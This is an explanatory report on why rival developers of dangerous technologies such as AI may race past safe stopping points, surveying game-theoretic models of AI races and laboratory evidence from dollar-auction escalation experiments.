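# Why developers of a technology may fail to stop at a safe point, and whether commitments can change that

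## What is a safe stopping point?

Some technologies become more dangerous as they become more capable. A company that trains a stronger AI system or a state that builds a more powerful weapon gains from each advance, but past some level, further advances carry a serious risk of disaster. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied why developers, including those who would prefer that everyone stopped, may continue past that level. Much of the vocabulary of this research comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

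Capability means what a technology can do, treated for simplicity as a position on one scale. The capability frontier is the most advanced level that any developer has reached. The safe threshold is the level beyond which further development carries a serious risk of disaster. Overshoot is development beyond the point at which the parties would stop if they could make binding agreements with one another. Crossing the safe threshold is not always overshoot, because rivals who could make such agreements might still choose to run some risk for a large enough gain.

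### Known, unknown and moving limits

If everyone knows where the threshold lies, the only open questions are whether developers will respect it and whether each trusts the others to do so. More often, developers know that danger lies somewhere ahead but not where. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), represents this uncertainty as a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 18 per cent. The danger is like a tripwire at an unknown distance, which a developer might touch with any step forward but cannot touch while standing still. In this model, stopping therefore ends the danger, and the developer keeps the income from whatever it has already built.

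The threshold can also move. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it advances at a constant speed as safety work proceeds; for AI, that work might be research on making systems do what people intend. Each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and the threshold's speed is between those two. There is no risk while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays the same or rises with distance, and a pause does not end it at once, because existing capabilities stay dangerous until safety work catches up. If safety work moves at half of racing speed, a developer that has raced one year's worth of progress past the threshold has to wait two years. The alternative is pacing, which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. When the threshold moves, choosing a safe stopping point is therefore largely a matter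 of choosing a safe speed.

Developers also discount later gains, meaning that they give them less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would wipe out the payment, it is worth about $37, because the two rates add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of a repeated game ending works like a rate of interest.

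### Where rivals would stop, and where competition leaves them

The rest of this report relies on two points on the capability scale. The first, the joint stop, is where rivals would stop under an agreement that each was sure the others would keep. The second is where they end up without such an agreement. Economists look for this second point by finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by leaving alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but there may be others, and it may not be a good outcome.

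This example shows the distance between the two points, using a profit formula from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* and invented numbers. Suppose a year of a firm's own development raises its profits by 5 per cent, while a year of its rival's development lowers them by 2 per cent. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every year.

Two firms that could bind each other would stop when the hazard reached 3 per cent, their net gain from moving together, after about 19 months. Without an agreement, each firm compares the hazard with its own gain of 5 per cent and leaves out the 2 per cent loss it causes the other, so both continue until the hazard reaches 5 per cent, after about 28 months. This nine-month overshoot doubles the total chance of disaster, from just under 3 per cent to just under 6.

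If α is a firm's gain from its own progress, β the harm from its rival's progress, and λ the hazard rate, firms acting jointly stop where λ = α − β, while competing firms stop where λ = α. The discount rate doesn't affect either stopping point because it shrinks the prospective gain and loss alike. This assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and they can go further if there is a delay.

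Stopping too early also means giving up benefits. A pair of firms that halted at the start of this example would lose growth of 3 per cent a year to escape a hazard of 1 per cent. For AI, Roussel and colleagues list breakthroughs in science and medicine and higher productivity as possible benefits of further development, and critics of a slowdown add that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in the lead. Overshoot therefore has to be judged against what stopping would give up. A pause under a moving limit delays many of the benefits, while disaster in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models ends the firms' profits for good, which is a reason to lean towards caution. How much caution is justified depends on the size of the hazard. For AI, Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent based on expert surveys, but warn that the surveys are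 very uncertain.

The joint stop is also best only for the parties themselves. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profit. A public that also counted its own deaths would usually want the firms to stop sooner.

### Two payoff tables

Much of the argument over whether rivals can stop is about which of two simple games they are playing. Two developers, A and B, each choose to stop or to race. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

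Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both stopped. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row.

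If A and B promise each other to stop, and B believes A completely, B still does better by racing, because B gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. The promise changes what B expects A to do, but it doesn't change B's payoffs. Enforcement does change them. A penalty of more than 1 for racing makes stopping the better reply to a rival who stops, and a penalty of more than 2 makes stopping better whatever the rival does.

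Assurance game:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference here is that racing past a rival who has stopped is now worth less than stopping alongside it, perhaps because a lone racer can still cause the disaster. A should stop if B stops and race if B races, so there are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which they stop. To stop, A needs enough confidence that B will too. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2 + p, so A stops once p is above two thirds. A promise from B that raises A's confidence from a half to three quarters is therefore enough to make A stop, even if breaking the promise carries no penalty.

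The required confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If the 4s are replaced with 10s, A needs a probability of only about 22 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that checks on a rival need not be perfect. They also distinguish commitment devices, which change the payoffs, from verification, which only lets each side see what the other is doing. Verification can be enough for both sides to stop in the assurance game, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who can see that its rival has stopped still does better by racing.

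Promises have a weakness even in the assurance game, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out. In the second table, a developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival stops and 2 if its rival races, so it has every reason to promise restraint it does not mean. On Aumann's reasoning, the promise then conveys nothing. Charness (1998), who tested this conjecture experimentally, notes that the economists Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but still suspected that talk would work. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found that talking beforehand moved players in laboratory games towards the better equilibrium. However, the effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile where players had a strict preference about what their opponent did.

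Public statements present the same difficulty. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, these answers express assurance-game preferences, but an executive with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would have had good reason to say the same thing.

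Which table fits depends heavily on how bad the parties think a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. When the states think losing control of it would do little harm, the only stable outcome is a race. If they expect more harm, they are in an assurance game, and if they expect still more, each state pauses whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, it can also end up pausing while the other races to overtake it. Katzke and Futerman think the assurance game fits superintelligence because a race would risk war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home. But they assume that governments recognise those dangers.

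### Four explanations and a test for bias

Incentives are the simplest explanation of overshoot. In the worked example both firms reasoned correctly and still went nine months too far.

Another explanation is psychological. Rivalry and time pressure may bring on competitive arousal, a heightened state in which winning itself becomes the aim. Developers may also put more into a failing or dangerous course because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Or they may misjudge the limit, either because they think the threshold is further away than it is or through normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did not lead to disaster.

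These explanations predict different behavior. Attachment to past spending should affect even a developer with no rival, whereas competitive arousal should fade when the rival leaves. A clearly marked limit should help people who had misjudged it but do little for people caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The remedies differ too, since a fine will do little to restrain a developer who believes the danger is years away.

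Three of the four lines of research have convenient starting points. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar in which the runner-up also has to pay, so two bidders can each find it worthwhile to bid more than a dollar. Barry Staw's 1976 investment study began the work on escalation of commitment, although FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it that had mixed results and one that failed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

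To separate bias from incentive, we can compare where developers stop with the competitive stopping point, which is as far as their own payoffs justify going. Passing the joint stopping point doesn't show bias, because rational rivals pass it too. In the worked example, incentives explain why firms continue up to a hazard of 5 per cent, but a firm still racing at 8 per cent would need another explanation.

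In Shubik's auction, the yardstick is exact. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that no equilibrium of the game brings in more than the value of the prize on average. A single auction that ends at three dollars could be bad luck, but if auctions bring in more than a dollar on average, bidders who care only about money are not in equilibrium.

That last condition causes most of the difficulty outside the laboratory. Experimenters can set the payoffs in cash, but nobody can directly observe how much a founder or a general values being first, and an observer who assumes they value it enough can make almost any race look rational. Beliefs raise a similar problem. A developer who puts the hazard at 1 per cent when the evidence points to 6 may be choosing sensibly given that belief, in which case the mistake is in the estimate. The estimate should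 be judged by what the developer could have known at the time, because a disaster makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were.

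## Would fully rational rivals go too far?

Economists have built several models of rival developers who estimate the hazard correctly and care only about their own payoffs. In most of these models, the rivals take more risk than they would under a binding agreement. The models differ on whether extra competitors increase the risk and whether the prospect of a bigger disaster would make developers more cautious.

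### Trading safety for speed

The oldest of these models, by Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, has several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

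If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that value is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

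With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08, a one-in-five chance of winning times a 0.4 chance that the AI works. If all five had taken full precautions, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.20, so the race leaves every team worse off even though none has made a mistake.

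The number of teams matters because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to fear from its own carelessness. Information matters too. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead, and takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and shortcuts count for a lot. Adding teams also lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than shortcuts, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a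 large field is unlikely to be weak. Less enmity lowers the risk in every case. At e = 0.5, the two-team figures fall to 0, 19 and 23 per cent.

In this model somebody always builds the AI, so the teams can be more or less careful but cannot stop. They also choose only once and at the same time, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint.

### How far competing firms carry a technology

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and choose when to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. The hazard depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and in the baseline version each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

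If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing raises all of the firm's later profits but also puts all of them at risk. The firm therefore follows the rule already described and continues as long as its proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate.

Now suppose both firms are still advancing when they reach the ceiling, the level at which neither would want to continue if the other stood still. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too, because going on alone isn't worth the risk. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. If it continues instead, it can do no better than if its rival stood still, and at the ceiling that is already worse than stopping. So the frontier never passes the ceiling in equilibrium.

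Fudenberg and Koh point out that a single firm would also stop at the ceiling if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Neither firm in the model believes this, but an outside observer could easily mistake the result for over-optimism.

The stopping point also has a floor, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. The last firm still developing the technology then has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had made no progress, so the frontier always reaches the floor. If the rival's progress has no effect on that proportional gain, the floor and ceiling coincide, and only one stopping point is possible.

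The following illustration is of that simple kind and uses invented numbers. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 0.10 to the logarithm of its profit, a gain of roughly 10 per cent, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 0.06. The hazard rate is 0.01 times the frontier, so it is 0.04 at a frontier of 4 and 0.10 at a frontier of 10. Both firms start with zero capability and a profit of 1, and each takes one year to add a unit of capability.

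Firms required to move and stop together therefore stop at a hazard of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, while competing firms stop at 0.10. The chance of a disaster before the frontier reaches x is 1 − e^(−0.005x²), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

| | Firms bound together | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier when they stop | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of disaster by then | 8% | 39% |
| Each firm's yearly profit if there is no disaster | 1.17 | 1.49 |
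| That profit times the chance of survival | 1.08 | 0.90 |

The last figure is below 1, so patient firms would have been better off if neither had started. The same is true at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, counting the profits earned along the way.

Neither firm stops earlier because halting alone would not end the danger. At a frontier of 7, both would gain from a joint halt, because another unit brings each of them 4 per cent at a hazard of 7 per cent. If only one firm halts, its rival still gains 10 per cent a unit from going on, so the rival continues to 10 and the hazard continues too. The firm that stopped gives up its own progress and avoids no risk. But at 10, a firm that stops makes its rival stop too. The rivals are therefore in something like a prisoner's dilemma below the ceiling and in an assurance game above it.

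Competition for market share can widen the gap between the joint stop and the competitive one. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the total prize grows with capability, and a firm's share of it depends on how far ahead it is. With values from the range they plot, a step forward raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level, and 0.5 of that comes from the rival's share. The joint stop is at a frontier of about 1.0, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Competing firms end up between 1.9 and 3.5, with a 44 to 78 per cent chance of disaster.

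### Would a worse disaster hold them back?

In the illustration, a more dangerous technology makes firms stop sooner. If the hazard rises twice as fast, competing firms stop at 5 instead of 10, and their total chance of disaster falls from 39 to 22 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In its model of two states, the first to deploy AGI pays a cost and takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

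Suppose the cost is 10, the prize is 30, the chance that the system is safe is 80 per cent and the loss from disaster is 100. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. Coming second is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. If these are the only options, a state will deploy first even though it expects a net loss. The expected loss from disaster is 20 either way, so its size doesn't affect the choice. If the disaster is ten times worse, the two figures become −186 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 14.

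In this example, deploying first beats coming second once the prize exceeds 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range because it raises the upper limit but not the lower one. If the loss is 1,000, the upper limit is 262.5.

This depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. The −20 is its payoff if the other side deploys immediately, with the same one-in-five chance of disaster. If the other side would also wait, waiting would be worth about zero, and neither would deploy for −6. Waiting might even be worth more than zero, since longer safety research makes the system more likely to be safe in Tan's set-up. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a state can preserve peace by not striking. The loss from war therefore still counts against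 striking, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a policy research organisation, allows for both possibilities. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and reaching it second is worth B. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

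A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 30, mutual acceleration and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and both countries prefer restraint.

Tan's cancellation also occurs in this game, but only when a country's rival accelerates. The country then incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out and it should accelerate too. If the rival holds back, the country can avoid c by holding back as well, so the size of c matters. Tan considers only the first case, on the grounds that the race is already under way and a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true at some moments in a race, such as the last weeks before a deployment that the other side can't see or influence. As a general claim, it assumes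 most of what Tan sets out to prove, because the main dispute is whether rivals would respond to restraint.

Abraham and colleagues also extend their game over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, countries earn interim returns that depend on their pace. In an example with the numbers above and c = 10, each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than acceleration would. At a 50 per cent chance, it has to earn at least 10 more. On this reasoning, countries in a prisoner's dilemma find restraint harder to sustain the closer they think AGI is.

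The size of the prize for coming second also matters. In the example with a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the state that comes second receives 40 per cent of the prize. But a state's belief that its own system is safer can make a race more likely. Suppose each state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost, so the state would deploy for any prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. The states that worry most about catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry. If both states hold this belief, at least one of them is wrong, so misjudgement causes part of the resulting race.

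### The most reckless rival, and the number of rivals

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who, unlike those discussed so far, differ in how much they want to win. Each rival chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a disaster that harms everyone. The rivals know how likely a disaster is at each level, and that likelihood depends only on the loosest restrictions any of them chooses.

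A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore doesn't make the world safer and only hurts its own chances of winning. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players adopt the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions can be. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because nobody can reduce the danger by being careful alone. Better equilibria may also exist, depending on how much a small technical lead improves a player's chances.

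Polborn measures this with an exponent, α. Between two players, one that is 10 per cent stronger wins 57 per cent of the time if α is 3 and 95 per cent of the time if α is 30. Suppose every player thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and that the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. Polborn's formula then gives these chances of disaster in the best equilibrium:

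| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

In this model, a developer with no rival would stay where the risk is zero. But two players in a decisive contest accept a 42 per cent chance of a disaster that they fear ten times as much as they want the prize.

Two rivals are also the worst case in the table, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually found that more teams meant more danger. The results differ because, in the older model, only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. A team in a large field seldom wins, so its own shortcuts seldom harm it. In Polborn's model any player can set off the disaster, and having more players doesn't make it less deadly for the one who causes it. A larger field does reduce the benefit of a shortcut, since a slightly stronger player still has many others to beat.

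Polborn's result holds the preferences of the most reckless player fixed while the field grows. In practice, each newcomer might be more reckless than anyone already there, and everyone else would then follow. Polborn's model also assumes that restrictions have no drawbacks in themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops that assumption and has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, these firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. So there is no general answer to whether fewer competitors would be safer.

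### How much the models can explain

All of these results depend on how much a shortcut improves the chance of winning, which Armstrong and colleagues represent by μ, Abraham and colleagues by x and Polborn by α. It matters just as much in the race to superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues describe, where a racing state gives up 15 per cent of its safety for speed. Against an equally advanced rival that pauses, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent if their measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 54 per cent if it is 1, so cutting corners helps little in an unpredictable field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and rightly concentrates on its size. The models establish that rational rivals can go too far, but their percentages depend on parameter values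 that the modellers chose.

Another weakness is the assumption that everyone knows the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly how it rises with capability, and Polborn's players know the odds at every level. Polborn himself doubts that real developers can be so precise. He recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, was prepared to halt it if the chance of vaporising the earth exceeded about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

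Disagreement about the hazard could take rivals well past the competitive stopping point. If one firm in the earlier illustration thinks the hazard is half what it really is, the same rule takes it to a frontier of 20 even after the other has stopped at 10, and the true chance of disaster rises from 39 to 86 per cent. Incentives explain why the firms go as far as 10, but the move from 10 to 20 is due to the mistaken estimate.

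The small number of players is less of a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling. They note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and so on down to the last firm, which has no reason to continue alone. But the argument depends on firms seeing each other's stops promptly and trusting each other to respond rationally. If news is slow enough or trust is low enough, firms could race forever.

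The models also imply that competition does not excuse continuing at every level of risk. If the hazard in the illustration were already above 10 per cent at the start, both firms would stop at once out of self-interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, where the safe threshold moves, a higher hazard also favours pacing over racing, as does faster progress on safety. A developer who says that competition forces it to continue is therefore also claiming that the hazard is still lower than its own gain from continuing, or that its rivals would not stop even if it stopped.

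### Can faster progress be safer?

This report has so far assumed that stopping is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that this is wrong for many dangers, and that faster technological progress can make an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, less likely ever to happen.

Their argument begins with state risk, which depends on the level of technology a society has reached. A society with nuclear weapons, for example, faces some chance of nuclear war every year whether or not it invents anything new. The total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years spent there. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period if later levels become safe, but if they never do, disaster comes eventually at any speed. Staying at a dangerous level also leads to disaster eventually, since even a constant risk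 of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a thousand years.

They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because people value extra consumption less and staying alive more as they become wealthier. The hazard may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and then fall as society pays to control them. In one numerical example, a ten-year leap forward in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to just under 66 per cent.

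One of the argument's conditions is that progress speeds up in all technologies, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology grows. The chance of survival is about 14 per cent if technology grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows with time to the power of 1.5.

The effect of speed also depends on the kind of risk. It is uncertain for transition risk, the danger that comes from the act of developing something new. If each new development carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, the total risk depends only on how far development goes. This is the case in *Racing to Ruin*, where neither faster nor slower progress makes a given frontier safer to reach. If faster development makes each step more dangerous, it can raise the total risk, although a good policy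 response may offset this. For pure transition risk, a complete stop is always the safest course.

The condition most relevant to competing developers is good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that policy strengthens the case for speed, but they assume a planner who makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety for society. They accept that slowing down can reduce total risk if policy fails badly enough and for long enough. Unless a government intervenes, two firms that develop a technology to a hazard of 10 per cent, when they would jointly have stopped at 4 per cent, are an example of such a failure.

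In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero if any risky technology already exists. This finding concerns technology as a whole, so it is compatible with stopping one especially dangerous line of work. In the earlier version, they suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

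## What do people do in escalating contests?

People may go further than the rational rivals in the models or stop sooner. Experimenters can find out which because they set the payoffs. Many experiments use contests in which the losers also pay, as companies and states do when they spend heavily on a race and come second.

### The dollar auction, bid by bid

In Shubik's auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder receives the dollar. Suppose that two people, A and B, raise the bidding five cents at a time. The first of two turning points that *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) describes comes when A has just bid 50 cents and B's last bid was 45. Stopping would cost B 45 cents, whereas winning at 55 cents would earn B 45 cents, so B bids again. The two bids now add up to $1.05, so the auctioneer makes a profit whoever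 wins.

The second comes when A has bid a dollar and B stands at 95 cents. B can no longer make a profit. But stopping costs B 95 cents for certain, while bidding $1.05 costs only five cents if A then gives up. If A bids again, B has lost another ten cents. B is risking ten cents for a chance at a dollar, so the raise makes sense if A is more than 10 per cent likely to give up. A then faces the same choice, since A would also have to raise by ten cents. The comparison is the same at two dollars or at twenty, because bidders lose the money they have already bid whether they raise or stop.

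So sensible decisions can carry the bidding well past a dollar. Suppose each bidder gives up with a probability of exactly 10 per cent at every turn. Raising then breaks even on average, so neither bidder has a reason to behave differently. About one in eight of the auctions that reach a dollar will go on to reach two. Ødegaard and Zheng find a range of equilibria that depend on two bidders escalating until they have used up everything they could gain. Bidders do better in other equilibria, where a third bidder stays in contention and leapfrogs the two leaders.

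Costanza concludes that the only truly rational course is never to enter, but if everyone else stayed out, a person who bid five cents would gain 95 cents. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found a solution in which one person bids and the escalation never starts. It applies to two people who know each other's budgets, bid in multiples of five cents, cannot make threats or deals, and do not bid when bidding would make no difference to them. If each has $2.50, the first bidder should open with 60 cents and the other should stay out.

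The reasoning works backwards from the largest possible bid, $2.50. A bidder at $1.55 would go straight to $2.50 if challenged, because another 95 cents would secure the dollar. A rival who understands this will not challenge a bidder at $1.55. By the same logic, a bidder at 60 cents would go straight to $1.55 if challenged, again for another 95 cents. After an opening bid of 60 cents, the rival could therefore win only by paying more than the dollar is worth.

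To use this solution, bidders need to know the budgets accurately. If each has $3.00 instead, the same reasoning gives an opening bid of 15 cents, so a bidder who misjudges the budgets by 50 cents will open with the wrong bid. States and companies seldom know exactly how much a rival is able or willing to spend.

### What bidders did

Shubik recommended playing the game with a large crowd at a party. He wrote in his article that spirits should be high and that people start to calculate only after at least two bids (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

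The psychologist Allan Teger ran the game in laboratories and classrooms, and described the results in a 1980 book, *Too Much Invested to Quit*. According to Costanza's review of it, the bidding almost always went well over a dollar. Several people usually joined in at first, but soon only two were still bidding. They had started for different reasons, but their motives became more alike as the bids approached a dollar: they wanted to show that they were the best, avoid the shame of quitting, punish the other bidder or get their money back. Each felt that the other must be crazy and was forcing them to continue, without noticing that the other was in the same position.

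Personality affected how people played but had little effect on how the auction ended. Students, heads of department and experts on game theory all bid more than a dollar. Classes of trainee military officers stood out for cheering the bidders on, asking for more auctions and going past a dollar two or three times in a row.

Bids in classroom auctions can far exceed the value of the prize. J. Keith Murnighan, a professor of management, sold a $20 bill to a class for $54, and in a second auction the bidding reached $2,000. But he had raised the minimum increase from $1 to $50 along the way, and he did not make the bidders pay in full, which the students may have expected, as Hafenbrädl and Woike point out in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*. The size of the class also matters, because a runaway auction needs only two stubborn people, and in a class of seventy they are the ones who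 will still be bidding at the end. Konrad and Morath (2019), in *Escalation in conflict games*, study this kind of selection as a possible reason that effort rises in contests with several stages.

Hafenbrädl and Woike removed most of these complications. Their participants bid anonymously for ten Swiss francs in groups of four, with no audience. Everyone first had to pass a test on the rules, and losses came out of their earnings from the session. The winning bid still exceeded ten francs in six of seven student groups. Winning bids averaged 14.64 francs, an average loss of 4.64 francs for the winners, and the runners-up paid too. No equilibrium of Shubik's auction brings in more than the prize on average, so these results are hard to explain as rational play for money, although seven groups is a small sample.

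Executives with at least seven years of professional experience did much the same. Four of their seven groups bid more than ten francs, and participants lost an average of about five francs each. Both the students and the executives learned from this. When they played again, only one student group and three executive groups bid more than ten francs.

*The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016), a laboratory study, compared bids with a stricter standard, an equilibrium in which the faster bidder offers the minimum, one hundredth of the prize, and the other leaves. Both individuals and two-person teams bid far more than that, but the teams came closer to the equilibrium.

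People do not always overbid, however. Hafenbrädl and Woike also ran the auction online, with a prize of 50 cents and a computer program as the opponent. In a study of 193 people, those given no special preparation bid up to 65 cents on average. In a later study of 1,001 people, those given no special preparation bid up to 42 cents on average, less than the prize. Still, 95 per cent of that group lost money, because the program kept bidding up to $1.10 and usually outlasted them.

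### Do people pay just to win?

One explanation for overbidding is that people enjoy winning and will pay for it. In a 2010 study, the economist Roman Sheremeta tested this directly by letting participants bid for a prize worth nothing. Many of them bid, although someone who cared only about money would not have.

Hafenbrädl and Woike accept that people value winning for its own sake but doubt that this explains behavior in the dollar auction. They had other students bid for the same ten francs in an ordinary auction, where the runner-up pays nothing. Two of these students overpaid, one by half a franc and the other by a quarter. A taste for winning should affect bids in both auctions, but these losses were very small compared with the average loss of 4.64 francs among winners of the dollar auction.

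The larger online study is weaker evidence for this point. Participants lost 36.5 cents on average in the dollar auction and gained about half a cent in the ordinary one, but their highest bids were similar, at 42 and 38 cents. Most of the difference therefore came from the rule that the runner-up pays.

### Competitive arousal

Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Murnighan drew on live and internet auctions in 2005 to propose another explanation, that rivalry and time pressure lead to competitive arousal. Hafenbrädl and Woike cite later work by Adam, Krämer and Müller that also links rivalry and time pressure to "auction fever". They add that calm people cannot foresee how they will feel during the contest, so they may not stick to plans they make beforehand.

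In one experiment, researchers asked 28 students to set themselves a limit before the auction. Twenty-four chose ten francs or less. The screen displayed each bidder's limit throughout and showed a warning when they passed it, but they could keep bidding. Eleven students bid more than their limit, and the bidding went past ten francs in five of the seven groups. In the large online study, 61 per cent of people who set a limit broke it. The average highest bid was 43 cents among people who set a limit and 42 cents among those who didn't.

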